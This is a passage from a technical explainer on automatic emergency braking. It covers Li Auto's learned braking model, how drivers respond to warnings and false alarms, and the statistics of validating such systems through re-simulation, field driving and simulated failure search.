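Li Auto's model, which Wang and colleagues described in June 2026, uses 60 frames of tracked positions and motions, not images. The model runs at 20 frames a second in the car, so 60 frames cover 3 seconds. The network condenses each road user's history into 64 numbers, compares the road users with one another and with the car, and outputs the probability that the car should brake now.

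Wang and colleagues had 10,000 human-labelled events for training. They cut these into overlapping 60-frame windows to make about a million examples, and 20 percent of the examples required braking. Li Auto's cars record far more driving than people could label, so the team also used up to a billion unlabelled windows.

The method uses two neural networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher estimates the probability that braking is necessary in an unlabelled window of driving, and the student is trained to match that estimate. The training software then tests the student on windows that people labelled. If the student's errors on these have grown, the software adjusts the teacher so that it gives different estimates. The human labels therefore influence training on a much larger amount of driving than people labelled.

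#### Removing doubtful labels

Annotators tolerate different amounts of risk, so they disagree about exactly when braking becomes necessary. Their inconsistent labels give the teacher network contradictory training signals. Wang and colleagues trained a preliminary model on the labelled windows and removed the ones it still got wrong (about 70,000, or 7 percent) from the teacher's labelled set. They did this only close to the moment of triggering, where people disagree most. They moved the recordings to the unlabelled pool so the networks could still learn from them without the disputed labels.

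A window can be hard to fit because its label is doubtful or because the danger is real and unusual, and this procedure does not distinguish the two. Results are better on average with the procedure, but failing to detect a rare kind of hazard would barely change an average over many scenarios.

#### Rejecting impossible dangers

The labelled events contained many hazards, while the unlabelled driving was nearly all uneventful. A teacher model trained on the labelled events sometimes gave a high probability of danger in clearly safe traffic. Wang and colleagues added a physics-based check. If the teacher's probability is above 0.9 but the TTC is more than 10 seconds, the check excludes the label from the student model's training and penalises the teacher.

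Without any of these corrections, such conflicts made up 0.22 per thousand training windows. In a pool of 100 million windows, that amounts to 22,000 examples that train the system to brake unnecessarily. With all the corrections, the share fell to 0.01 per thousand, or about 1,000 windows.

### What the two scores measure

Wang and colleagues compared the methods by replaying recorded driving in 15-second segments. The car follows the recording until the software triggers, then a model of the brakes determines its speed.

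The safety score is an average over 2,000 accident scenarios. The car scores 100 if it avoids the collision. Otherwise it scores the percentage of its speed that it lost before impact, so a car that triggers braking at 60 km/h and hits the obstacle at 45 km/h scores 25. The comfort score is an average over 6,000 scenarios that were safe but likely to mislead the software. The car scores 100 if it does not brake, and otherwise 100 minus the percentage of its speed lost to unnecessary braking. The learned methods in the table that use unlabelled driving data had 100 million windows of it.

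| Method | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Li Auto's hand-written rules | 47.5 | 96.2 |
| Learning from labelled events only | 47.9 | 92.7 |
| Unmodified teacher and student | 62.4 | 81.7 |
| With doubtful labels removed | 64.7 | 95.9 |
| With the TTC check and penalty | 66.7 | 97.2 |
| Final method, with both corrections | 67.8 | 97.7 |

The neural network trained only on labelled events was hardly safer than the rules and braked unnecessarily more often. Adding unlabelled driving data produced most of the safety gain, but without the corrections it lowered comfort by 11 points compared with training on labelled events alone. Two simpler ways of using unlabelled data also improved safety but reduced comfort, with safety and comfort scores of 58.8 and 89.2 for one and 62.4 and 85.7 for the other.

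The final method beat the rules on both scores, so in these scenarios the learned score separates threats from harmless situations better. Its comfort score of 97.7 is equivalent to 140 unnecessary full stops in 6,000 scenarios, or 280 unnecessary brakings that halve the car's speed. The rules' score is equivalent to about 226 unnecessary full stops. The company picked these scenarios for their difficulty, so these are not rates for everyday driving.

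The safety score kept rising as the unlabelled training data grew from a million windows to a billion, while comfort stayed about the same. The number of training steps did not change. Li Auto put the version trained on a billion windows into its cars.

The score depends on the fraction of speed lost, so slowing from 20 km/h to 10 earns the same 50 points as slowing from 100 to 50, although the second prevents far more harm. The accident scenarios carry no penalty for braking much too early. Other road users move exactly as they did in the recording, whatever the car does. A pedestrian who jumped back because the car kept coming still jumps back when it slows, and a driver behind does not respond to its brake lights. The simulation therefore cannot show whether earlier braking would lead to more rear-end collisions.

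### In customers' cars

Li Auto first ran the model for 10 million km in shadow mode, in which it could not brake, and reviewers judged more than 100 triggers justified for each false one. The company then let the model brake, and the cars drove more than a billion km in six months. They covered 35 percent more distance per accident than cars that relied on rules alone, or 26 percent fewer accidents per kilometre.

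The ratio comes only from the 10 million km in shadow mode. Wang and colleagues give no ratio for the billion km in which the car really braked, and they withheld the absolute counts for compliance reasons. Given how they calculated it, the ratio can exceed 100 only if there were more than 100 justified triggers, or at least one every 100,000 km. If there were only slightly more than 100, with a single false trigger, chance alone could explain the result even if the long-run ratio were as low as about 18 to 1. If there were thousands, the ratio would be much more certain.

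Even a precise ratio would not reflect missed detections. The distance between accidents does, which makes it the more valuable of the two results, but it also reflects every other difference between the two groups of cars.

Wang and colleagues do not say whether the comparison cars drove in the same months and places or had the same sensors and computers. Other software may have changed too. According to Li Auto's *2025 Annual Report*, the company began full-scale deployment of a new assisted-driving model in September 2025 in cars with its more advanced hardware. If the cars with the learned trigger received that update and the others did not, it could account for some of the 35 percent.

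The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Li Auto counted accidents from customers' reports and from impact sensors in the bodywork, which would also register the car being hit from behind. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) does little to prevent such collisions, so a 26 percent fall in all accidents implies a much larger fall in those it can influence. That is possible, since the simulated gain over the rules was also large, but a trial that randomly assigned the two versions to similar cars would be much more convincing.

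#### Claims by carmakers

Wang and colleagues describe their model as the first learned AEB model in mass production. Another Chinese carmaker, NIO (2024), had announced the "Industry's First End-to-End AEB" in a software update on 11 July 2024, almost two years earlier. CnEVPost's *Nio Brings Enhanced AEB Function Based on End-to-end Tech to Its Cars* (2024) repeats the company's statement that the function learns from human driving. It is hard to compare the two claims because NIO's announcement contains no technical detail. Li Auto has published much more about its system.

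The companies' counts of prevented accidents are not very useful. NIO said that AEB triggered 94,515 times in July 2024, up 41.6 percent on June, and counted each activation as a potential accident averted, according to a report on the investment platform Moomoo. The new software arrived that month, but activations could have risen because it caught more threats, because it braked falsely more often, or because the cars drove further. According to Li Auto's annual report, its active safety features had helped users avoid over 12 million potential accidents by the end of 2025. That is about eight for each of the 1.54 million cars the company had delivered, and most of those situations would surely have ended without a crash.

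### Rules around a learned trigger

Li Auto's TTC check works during training. Wang and colleagues do not say whether any rules also run beside the model in the car, but their figures suggest that something does. The teacher gave a high probability of danger at a TTC above 10 seconds in 1 of every 100,000 windows. At 20 decisions a second, a model with that error rate would make this mistake about once every 1.4 hours. Even if the errors came in runs of ten, there would be one run every 14 hours, or about 14,000 in 10 million km at an average of 50 km/h. A ratio of 100 justified activations to each false one would then require a justified activation every 7 km. Unless the student trained on a billion windows is far better than this teacher, or some of the windows came from cars that were barely moving, the car must filter the model's output, for instance by requiring several high scores in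 a row.

The same TTC check could veto braking in the car with little computation. Even at 145 km/h, a driver who starts braking 10 seconds before reaching a stationary obstacle needs only 2 m/s² to stop, so on anything but ice there is no emergency yet. The main exception is a vehicle ahead that has just begun to brake. For two cars at 80 km/h, 20 metres apart, the TTC stays above 10 seconds for the first third of a second after the front car starts braking at 6 m/s², so the veto would delay the reaction by at most that long.

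A veto removes false activations but does not prevent misses. To limit misses, engineers can let a rule brake even when the learned score is low, for example when the required deceleration reaches the tyres' limit. This brings back the rule's own false activations, which are most frequent at junctions. A carmaker could restrict the rule to vehicles in the same lane, where it is most reliable, and leave crossing traffic to the model.

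Some driverless designs already give a rule this role. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, a learned model plans the car's path every half second, while a rule checks that path up to ten times a second and can only slow the car along it. Pan and colleagues designed a backup brake with its own lidar, so it can respond to an obstacle that the main perception system has lost.

Rules that use the same object list as the model do not offer this protection, because an object that the tracker drops is missing for both. Training on unlabelled data cannot correct this either. If perception missed an obstacle in a recording, the teacher model's input does not indicate danger, the TTC check detects no conflict, and the student model is trained to classify the situation as safe.

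## How drivers respond to warnings and unexpected braking

Even an accurate warning prevents a crash only if the driver notices it, believes it and brakes in time. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can brake without the driver, but the driver can cancel it, and the driver behind has to react to the sudden braking.

### Why a warning comes earlier than braking

AEB can wait until the last moment to brake, but a warning has to come earlier to give the driver time to react, usually about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Distracted drivers need longer. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distracted people in a driving simulator with a phrase-matching task on a touchscreen. In earlier tests, this task drew about 25 glances a minute and delayed drivers' response to a braking car ahead by 0.4 seconds.

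The table gives the distance from a stationary obstacle at which each function must act on a dry road. The warnings allow 1.5 seconds for the driver to react.

| Speed | AEB, full braking | Warning, if the driver then brakes fully | Warning, if the driver then brakes at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 11 m | 32 m | 40 m |
| 80 km/h | 27 m | 61 m | 83 m |
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 85 m | 119 m |

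Many harmless situations fall within the extra distance. An attentive driver who stops from 80 km/h at a comfortable 3 m/s² starts braking 82 metres from the obstacle, so a warning at 83 metres sounds just before the driver would have braked anyway. A warning timed for full braking comes later, but an ordinary stop can still trigger it, because once this driver has slowed to 49 km/h, 30 metres from the obstacle, the gap is too short for a 1.5-second reaction followed by full braking. The driver never comes close to the AEB limit, because the gap is always three times the distance that full braking needs. Software can withhold the warning while the driver's foot is on the brake, but it cannot reliably predict whether a driver who has not yet braked is about to.

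*Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2016), a joint study by the University of Michigan and General Motors, measured warning rates in 1,958 customers' cars over about a year. Drivers could set the warning timing to far (earliest), medium or near (latest). The median rate of imminent-collision warnings per 100 miles (161 km) was 1.1 on far, 0.75 on medium and 0.54 on near. Only 19 percent of the warnings were for a vehicle that was slowing and 0.4 percent for one that had stopped, the situations most likely to end in a rear-end crash. In 47 percent of warnings, the system was no longer tracking the vehicle ahead four seconds later, for instance because the driver had changed lanes.

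Automatic braking is far rarer than warnings. *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018), by the same group, followed 1,021 Cadillacs over nearly 12 million miles and counted 1,237 interventions by AEB or its brake-support function, about one every 10,000 miles. The earlier study found about one warning every 70 miles. That is roughly 140 warnings for each intervention, although the two sets of cars had different sensors.

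The warnings made drivers only slightly quicker to brake. In the 2016 study, cars with the warning switched off still recorded when it would have sounded. Drivers on the far setting began braking 0.11 seconds sooner than drivers with the warning off, and 0.07 seconds sooner when the vehicle ahead was slowing or stopped. Even these differences can matter, because small delays in braking raise impact speed steeply. The benefit is probably larger for people who were not looking, because Flannagan and colleagues left out anyone who took more than 3 seconds to brake. Drivers also chose their own settings, and those who switch warnings off may differ in other ways.

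Warnings, like braking, can be timed to suit the driver's attention. In a US research project, LeBlanc, Eby and colleagues (2008) found that adapting warnings to attention cut forward alerts by 60 to 70 percent and might give inattentive drivers more time. The approach depends on measuring attention correctly, but a driver with eyes on the road may still be thinking about something else.

### False alarms and trust

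Most collision alarms are unnecessary because real collisions are so rare (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997, *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*). Psychologists call people's declining response to such alarms the "cry wolf" effect.

According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) found that people did worse with an aid than without it when its reliability was below roughly 0.70 to 0.75. This can happen because people often keep depending on an aid even when its reliability has fallen below that limit.

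Lees and Lee tested whether drivers respond differently to different kinds of unneeded alarm. They randomly assigned 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 to four groups, three with a warning system and one without. Half of each group also did a touchscreen task. Every driver met the same 17 events on a 27-minute simulated drive at 56 km/h. Five were real hazards, such as a parked car pulling out, and all three warning systems sounded an alarm for each. The other 12 were harmless, such as a vehicle drifting briefly into the lane. One system also gave a nuisance alarm at each harmless event. Another also gave 12 false alarms about 100 metres before or after the harmless events, where the driver could not connect the alarm with anything on the road.

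| System | Alarms | Drivers braked for the 12 extra alarms | Speed lost | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | – | – | 3.3 |
| With nuisance alarms | 17 | 82% of the time | 12 km/h | 3.8 |
| With false alarms | 17 | 35% of the time | 0.8 km/h | 2.5 |

The nuisance alarms did not damage drivers' trust, apparently because drivers could see what had caused them. At four of the real hazards, drivers who had received nuisance alarms braked more often than any other group. Drivers who had received false alarms slowed less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warning system. At the fifth hazard, where a parked car pulled out very suddenly, the type of system made no detectable difference.

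Only 29 percent of the alarms from each imperfect system were correct, yet distracted drivers still lifted off the accelerator sooner with either system than with none. This contradicts Wickens and Dixon less directly than it seems to, because reliability in such experiments usually includes the times when an aid was correctly silent, and a car's warning system is correctly silent almost all the time. Alarms were also very frequent, at about one per mile, roughly 100 times the rate in the field trial that Lees and Lee cite for comparison. Drivers may well tolerate nuisance alarms for half an hour but resent them after a year.

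Evidence from real cars gives little support to a strong cry-wolf effect. In the 2016 GM study, drivers failed to brake within 3 seconds of 19 percent of warnings about a slowing vehicle, 24 percent of those about a stopped vehicle, and 81 percent of those where the system soon lost track of the vehicle ahead. Drivers seem to respond to a warning by looking, then decide what to do based on what they see. Some drivers who did not brake may have coasted or steered instead, so even the 19 percent figure does not measure lost trust.

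*Imperfect vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, by Maltz and Shinar, reports a simulator experiment in which 43 people drove while doing a second task. Distracted drivers left a longer gap in response to the less reliable system's alarms, whereas the more reliable versions led them to rely on the system and eventually follow more closely.

### Switching the systems off

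Drivers mostly leave forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) on. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) found FCW or AEB active in 96 percent of nearly 2,400 vehicles checked at dealerships around Washington, D.C., compared with 93 percent eight years earlier. Part of the reason is that many newer cars don't let drivers turn these systems off. In the Cadillacs, which did have an off setting, the full warning and braking system was on for 96 percent of driving time.

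The form of the warning affects whether drivers keep it on. In the 2016 GM study, the forward collision warning was off 6 percent of the time for Cadillac drivers who had chosen seat vibration and 17 percent for Chevrolet drivers, whose cars could only beep. For lane-departure warnings, the figures were 38 and 71 percent. Cadillac and Chevrolet buyers may differ in other ways, but 90 percent of the Cadillac drivers who had the choice preferred vibration. Frequency probably matters too, since lane warnings were off more of the time and came at a median of 37 per 100 miles, more than 30 times as often as forward collision warnings.

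Drivers particularly resent a warning that repeats at the same bridge or sign every day. In a University of Michigan trial, a combined warning system gave 3.3 forward warnings per 100 miles, of which 1.8 were invalid, according to Transport Topics' *Integrated Safety Systems Get High Marks From Drivers Who Participated in Testing*. The researchers thought drivers would almost certainly have rated the system higher if it had repeated fewer warnings at fixed objects.

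Surveys find that drivers switch these systems off at much higher rates. In *Is technology ruining new cars?*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, 54 percent of 1,584 car owners surveyed in January 2025 said they turned off at least one of five assistance features at least some of the time. CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows* puts the figure for AEB at 34 percent in Britain and 16 percent in Australia. The Australian figure looks like a misreading of Suncorp's *New AAMI Crash Index research*, in which one in five drivers had disabled safety features. The 16 percent appears to be a share of that fifth, or about 3 percent of all drivers.

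The British survey's 34 percent can be consistent with the 96 percent at American dealerships. The survey counts a driver who switches AEB off for one journey, but a dealership checking the car on another day would find the system on. Some owners may also confuse AEB with a feature that intervenes more often, such as lane keeping.

### When the car brakes by itself

A driver who does not expect emergency braking may have a foot on the accelerator. Bundeswehr University Munich's *ADAS Automatic Emergency Brake System* describes test drives in which people passed a roadside structure several times before a cube flew out of it into the car's path and the car braked. Cameras and sensors recorded the drivers' eyes, steering and pedal use. The researchers also tested false activations.

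Hard braking throws the driver forward, which pushes a foot on the accelerator further down. The car therefore disables the accelerator during the emergency stop, but it would surge forward when the brakes released if the driver's foot were still on the pedal. After a number of trials in which this happened, designers required the driver to move from the accelerator to the brake and back before the car will drive on. The same effect makes it harder to let drivers cancel the braking by flooring the accelerator, because the software has to distinguish a deliberate push from one caused by the braking.

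Most real interventions are too short for the driver to do much about them. In the Cadillacs, 54 percent lasted no more than 0.08 seconds and happened at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less. Above that speed, automatic braking events longer than 0.08 seconds lasted 0.34 seconds on average and slowed the car by only 0.5 mph. The rare interventions that combined automatic braking with brake support lasted 1.27 seconds on average and slowed the car by 16 mph (26 km/h). Drivers also braked in about half of all the automatic braking events, so in many cases they too had judged that braking was needed.

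A long, unnecessary stop endangers more than the car directly behind, because reaction delays add up along a line of cars, as *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) explains. Suppose cars are travelling at 80 km/h, 15 metres apart, and the first brakes at 4 m/s² until it stops. Each driver starts braking 1 second after the car directly ahead does. A car covers 22 metres in that second, 7 more than the gap, so each driver has 7 metres less to stop in than the one in front. The second car must brake at 4.5 m/s², the third at 5.2, the fourth at 6.2 and the fifth at 7.5. The sixth would need 9.6 m/s², more than a dry road allows, so it hits the fifth. A driver who had left a 25-metre gap could have braked less hard than the car ahead.

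Warnings can also make a driver brake unnecessarily, though the risk to the car behind seems small. In the simulator study *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, more than two thirds of drivers lifted off the accelerator after a false warning, but only 6.2 percent braked. Nuisance alarms are a bigger concern. In Lees and Lee's experiment, drivers slowed by 12 km/h on average when an alarm drew their attention to a real but harmless vehicle, and a driver following closely would have to respond.

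### Relying on the system

The opposite worry is that drivers trust the system too much and watch the road less. In Maltz and Shinar's simulator study, more reliable warnings had this effect. Lees and Lee found that drivers spent no more time on the touchscreen task with a warning system than without one, but these drivers had less than half an hour to form a habit.

Flannagan and colleagues argue that AEB acts too seldom for people to learn to rely on it. During the year, AEB never intervened in 44 percent of the Cadillacs, and 65 percent never had an intervention lasting more than 0.08 seconds above 10 mph. The argument is reasonable for reliance learned from experience, but drivers can also come to rely on AEB because of an advertisement or a salesperson's promise. The study did not record where drivers were looking.

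Drivers get warnings often enough to become used to them, so the 2016 study is a better test. It found no substantial evidence of harmful adaptation over about a year. Drivers who began with unusually short or long following distances moved towards the average, and the rate of forward warnings fell over time whether the system was on or off. The researchers attributed the change in following distance to drivers getting used to a new car. Following distance is only an indirect sign of attention, though, because a distracted driver can keep a normal gap.

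The evidence of reliance is stronger for functions that work continuously. The AAA Foundation, a US road-safety research charity, surveyed owners of 2016 and 2017 cars with driver assistance. Digital Trends reports that 29 percent were comfortable paying attention to other activities while using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Among owners with blind-spot monitoring, 30 percent did not look back before changing lanes. IIHS has warned that partial automation, which controls both steering and speed, can give drivers a false sense of security and bore them until they stop paying attention, according to *IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes*. Many cars combine these functions with AEB, so a driver may pay less attention because of the cruise control and then need the emergency brake.

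## Testing before release

Before a carmaker lets software apply the brakes in customers' cars, it needs to know how often the system will brake when there is no hazard and how often it will miss a real one. Tests that create hazards on demand can reveal missed detections but are poor at finding false activations, which turn up on long drives with almost no real hazards.

### What each kind of test can show

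Engineers can stage a rare crash repeatedly on a test track with the real car, sensors and brakes, which is why regulators and rating organisations also use tracks. But track tests cover few conditions. Testing four values each of speed, lighting, weather, clothing, direction of approach and type of road user gives 4,096 combinations, and running each five times at 50 runs a day would take more than a year. A track also has no bridges, trench plates or parked vans unless engineers put them there, so the absence of false activations on a track is weak evidence that they will be rare on public roads.

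In a closed-loop simulation, the software controls a simulated car, and its braking changes what the simulated sensors pick up next. Engineers can run hundreds of thousands of dangerous situations without hurting anyone and repeat them after every change. The results depend on how well the simulator models sensors, brakes and people, and on the mix of situations tested. The car-following trials by Pan and colleagues, for example, provided almost no information about false braking because nearly all of them involved dangerous situations.

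In re-simulation, test cars record sensor data on real drives, and engineers replay the recordings through each new version of the software. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common industry practice. Because the recording is fixed, the recorded car drives on even when the new software would have braked. Wang and colleagues let the replayed car slow down after a trigger, but all other road users still moved as recorded.

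In field tests, trained drivers use public roads in cars with the final hardware. This can reveal unforeseen causes of false braking. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten these drives and concluded that none could fully replace them. However, field tests are expensive, hazards are rare, and a good driver deals with them when they appear.

Shadow mode, in which the system runs without braking the car, extends the field test to far more cars. Li Auto tested this way for 10 million km. Shadow mode reveals false activations but not misses, and it can't show how the driver or the traffic behind would have reacted to the braking.

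### Why a recording doesn't show whether braking was necessary

Suppose a test car approaches the end of a queue at 80 km/h. The software would have braked at a time to collision (TTC) of 1.6 seconds. The driver brakes hard 0.2 seconds later and stops about 4 metres short. The recording shows no crash, but there would have been one if the driver had been looking at a phone. To classify the trigger, engineers need to know what would have happened if the driver had not braked, which no sensor can record.

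A driver's braking can also hide misses. If the driver brakes before the software triggers, the time to collision (TTC) may never fall to the trigger threshold, and the recording can't show whether the software would have braked in time if the driver hadn't.

Companies usually ask people to watch the recordings and decide whether the braking was justified. Two reviewers may disagree about the same scene, and they often don't know which object triggered the braking. If the scene looks dangerous for some other reason, they may approve of braking for a vehicle that wasn't there.

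### Comparing the prediction with what happened

Betschinske and Peters replaced part of this judgement with a rule. An AEB program triggers when it predicts a collision, and the recording shows what the other road user did next. Their method constructs a hypothetical car that follows the real car's path but keeps the acceleration the real car had at the moment of the prediction, as if the driver had noticed nothing. The other road user moves as recorded. If the two touch within the 5 seconds that the prediction covers, the activation counts as justified.

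A car travelling at 50 km/h is 22 metres behind one that has almost stopped to turn off the road, which gives a time to collision (TTC) of 1.6 seconds. If the turning car clears the lane in 1.2 seconds, the following car would have passed behind it even if it had not braked, so the automatic braking was false. If the turning car needs 2 seconds, the following car would have hit it, so the automatic braking was justified even though the real driver slowed down and there was no collision.

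For an activation to count as correct, the method also requires that the real car and the object never overlapped in the recording. If the software reports a bridge as a stopped vehicle and the car drives under it, the car appears to pass through the "vehicle", so the activation counts as false. A real collision would produce the same overlap, so testers have to document collisions separately.

Betschinske and Peters applied the method to their own simple AEB program, which would have braked 358 times in five sets of drone recordings. They dropped 108 events in which one of the two road users left the picture too early, and 46 with possible data errors. Of the remaining 204 events, the method classified 36 as justified and 168 as false.

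Three people with a background in automotive engineering then rated the same events on a five-point scale while watching overhead replays. All three gave the same overall rating in 73 percent of events. Any two raters differed by 0.40 points on average, and the raters differed from the method by 0.31. After they saw the method's verdicts, their median rating agreed with 34 of the 36 justified classifications and almost all of the false ones. This agreement is weaker evidence, because people who have seen a verdict may accept it.

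#### Where the method goes wrong

The researchers wanted the method to err only by calling justified activations false. It did this when the car passed very close to a cyclist or another road user without contact, though some raters would have considered those activations justified. It would also do this when a driver swerved at the last moment, because the hypothetical car follows the real path, including the swerve.

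But the method probably also classified some false activations as justified. At least one rater was neutral or disagreed in 21 of the 36 events that it classified as justified. In 18 of them, the car was still accelerating or only lightly braking, and a change in acceleration of much less than 1 m/s² would have prevented the collision. In the other three, the hypothetical car reached the other road user's path more than a second later than the program had predicted. If all 21 were false, the justified share would fall from 18 to 7 percent. Betschinske and Peters suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as the required deceleration, but its threshold would again be a matter of judgement.

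The researchers propose using the method alongside human reviewers, not in place of them. The rule applies the same standard to every event and identifies the object that triggered the braking. People can recognise a near miss that the rule counts as a false activation, or a track that moves in an impossible way. However, all three raters missed one event in which the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped, although they had instructions to flag such cases. A company could have people rate each event before they see the rule's result, then review the disagreements together. The drone recordings gave the method nearly complete tracks. A test car's own sensors lose track of objects, so the rule would count more activations as false.

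### How far to drive

Once reviewers have classified the activations, engineers can calculate how much driving is enough. If false activations occur at random at an average rate of r per kilometre, the chance of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−rd). To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one per million km, the test must be long enough that a system exactly at that limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. This requires rd to be at least ln 20, or about 3.0, so the cars must drive about 3 million km without a false activation. Fifty cars covering 400 km a day would need 150 days.

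The same reasoning applies to misses. If a system brakes in time for 95 percent of real hazards, its chance of handling n hazards without a miss is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 59. A test that allows one or two misses needs more hazards to give the same confidence.

| Failures during the test | Distance to show under one false activation per million km | Hazards to show at least 95% success |
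|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million km | 59 |
| 1 | 4.7 million km | 93 |
| 2 | 6.3 million km | 124 |

Hazards are rare, so testing a system on enough of them takes a lot of driving. If automatic braking is really needed once every 500,000 km, the illustrative figure used earlier, it takes about 30 million km to encounter the 59 hazards needed to show 95 percent success. Showing 99 percent success takes 299 hazards, or about 150 million km. Fifty-nine runs at the same dummy don't count as 59 hazards, because they repeat one situation. A company that wants to show 95 percent success for pedestrians at night needs 59 hazards of that kind.

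A system has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. A system whose true rate is half the limit, or one false activation per 2 million km, has only a 22 percent chance of driving 3 million km without a false activation. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 percent.

The distance also depends on the confidence level. ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards caused by a system's limitations rather than by a fault, uses the same formula. Its worked example uses 67 percent confidence, which would reduce the distance here to 1.1 million km. At 99 percent, the distance would be 4.6 million km.

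#### Ways to get the sum wrong

Testers must choose the length of the drive before it starts. Suppose a company plans to drive 3 million km, but extends the test to 4.7 million after one false activation and to 6.3 million after two. Each row of the table is correct on its own, but the extensions give a system whose false-activation rate is exactly at the limit extra chances to pass, raising its overall chance of passing from 5 to about 9 percent. Betschinske and colleagues note that some statistical tests allow checks during the drive, but need stricter settings to give the same guarantee.

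The formula also assumes that the test drives resemble customers' driving. If a bridge causes false braking, test cars that never pass such a bridge won't reveal the problem, however far they drive. A single review error can also change the result. If justified triggers occur once every 100,000 km, reviewers examine about 30 during the test, and mistaking one false activation for a justified one turns a failure into a pass.

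#### Shortening the drive

Some of the methods that Betschinske and colleagues review make the target less strict. The ISO 21448 example compares the rate of false braking with the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, although most false braking doesn't end in a collision. If one false activation in ten caused a collision, a company could allow ten times as many false activations and drive a tenth of the test distance, but it would have to justify the one-in-ten figure.

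Engineers can also estimate the rate of false braking from false collision predictions, which are more common because most don't last long enough to trigger braking. They can estimate the rate of false predictions fairly quickly, then multiply it by the share that lead to braking. If they take that share from recordings made with an older system, they have to show that it still holds for the new one, and there is no established way to do so.

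### After a software update

Earlier test results may not hold after a software update, because even a small change can alter a system's behaviour considerably. Retraining a neural network can change its response to every scene, including scenes where engineers intended no change. A fleet that needs 150 days to test each version can't keep up with an update every three months.

When the software changes, engineers can reuse old recordings and their labels for what was really on the road, but they have to rerun the new software on them. If they have shown that replay gives the same results as the car, they can avoid a new field test for each software change during development. Recordings are harder to reuse when the hardware changes, because a sensor with another resolution or mounting position produces different data. Even the way a car vibrates can affect its sensors. In 2021 the parts maker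 ZF announced a system that converts old recordings into what a new sensor would have captured, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details of how it works.

If engineers correct every false activation in a set of recordings and then replay the same set, the system will get a perfect score, but that score won't show how it will perform on new roads. They also need to test the system on recordings that nobody has used for development.

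Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a middle way between reusing old evidence in full and discarding it. In their example, an automated vehicle has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. An assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80 percent confident, for each season, that the vehicle fails in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios. The method uses the least favourable starting belief that fits these statements.

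After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84 percent confident that the vehicle fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 90 percent, about as much as another 120 summer scenarios would have. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, up to a limit that depends on the assessor's starting beliefs and on the failure rate in question. More failure-free summer scenarios would keep raising it.

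The vehicle's software stays the same in this example, and the researchers leave updates to future work. For an update, the assessor would need a reason to believe the new version is no worse than the old one. This is much harder to support than a claim about the weather, because new software can improve on average and still get worse at detecting some objects, such as trailers.

### Searching for rare failures

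Engineers can search for failures in a simulator instead of waiting for them to happen. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) present a framework called REAL and test it on a simple pedestrian AEB system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The system uses a YOLO detector to find pedestrians and a hand-written rule to brake when a detected pedestrian is close enough.

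In one testing method, a grammar defines the possible scenarios by combining factors such as the pedestrian's size, direction and clothing, and the weather. An evolutionary algorithm generates scenarios from the grammar, runs them, and favours those that lead to collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking when producing the next batch. A filter removes failures in conditions the system was never meant to handle, such as extreme fog.

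Bennaceur and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. The detector, trained on ordinary photographs, was unreliable even in the 25 baseline runs. It consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger braking, but did better with adults. It sometimes missed an adult who crossed at short distance, perhaps because of background clutter, and bright clothing delayed braking for an adult at least once. In moderate fog, the system missed children in all five runs and sometimes braked late for adults.

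They tried several repairs:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detector | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Retraining on 1,000 simulated examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% |
| Retraining on 50 failure examples | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

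Researchers attributed the larger detector's late braking to its computing time, which rose from 5.6 to 7.2 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so something else probably contributed.

The evidence for the successful repairs also has limits. The retraining images came from CARLA itself, so the detector may have learned what children look like in that simulator. A collision rate of 8 percent in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 23 percent. Bennaceur and colleagues give no rate of unnecessary braking for the version that brakes from 30 percent confidence, although a lower threshold would normally increase it. An earlier change to the detector and its thresholds reduced misses but increased unnecessary braking. The researchers acknowledge the simulator's limited realism, and they did not compare REAL with another approach.

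Using an algorithm to search for failures is a good way to find weaknesses, but the share of failures it finds is not the failure rate on the road, because the algorithm favors scenarios likely to cause failures. To get that rate, engineers have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs in traffic. If the search included children in fog 1,000 times as often as they occur in traffic, each failure in those scenarios should count as a thousandth of a failure. The traffic frequencies come from real driving data, so the search still depends on field tests.

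### The gap between simulation and reality

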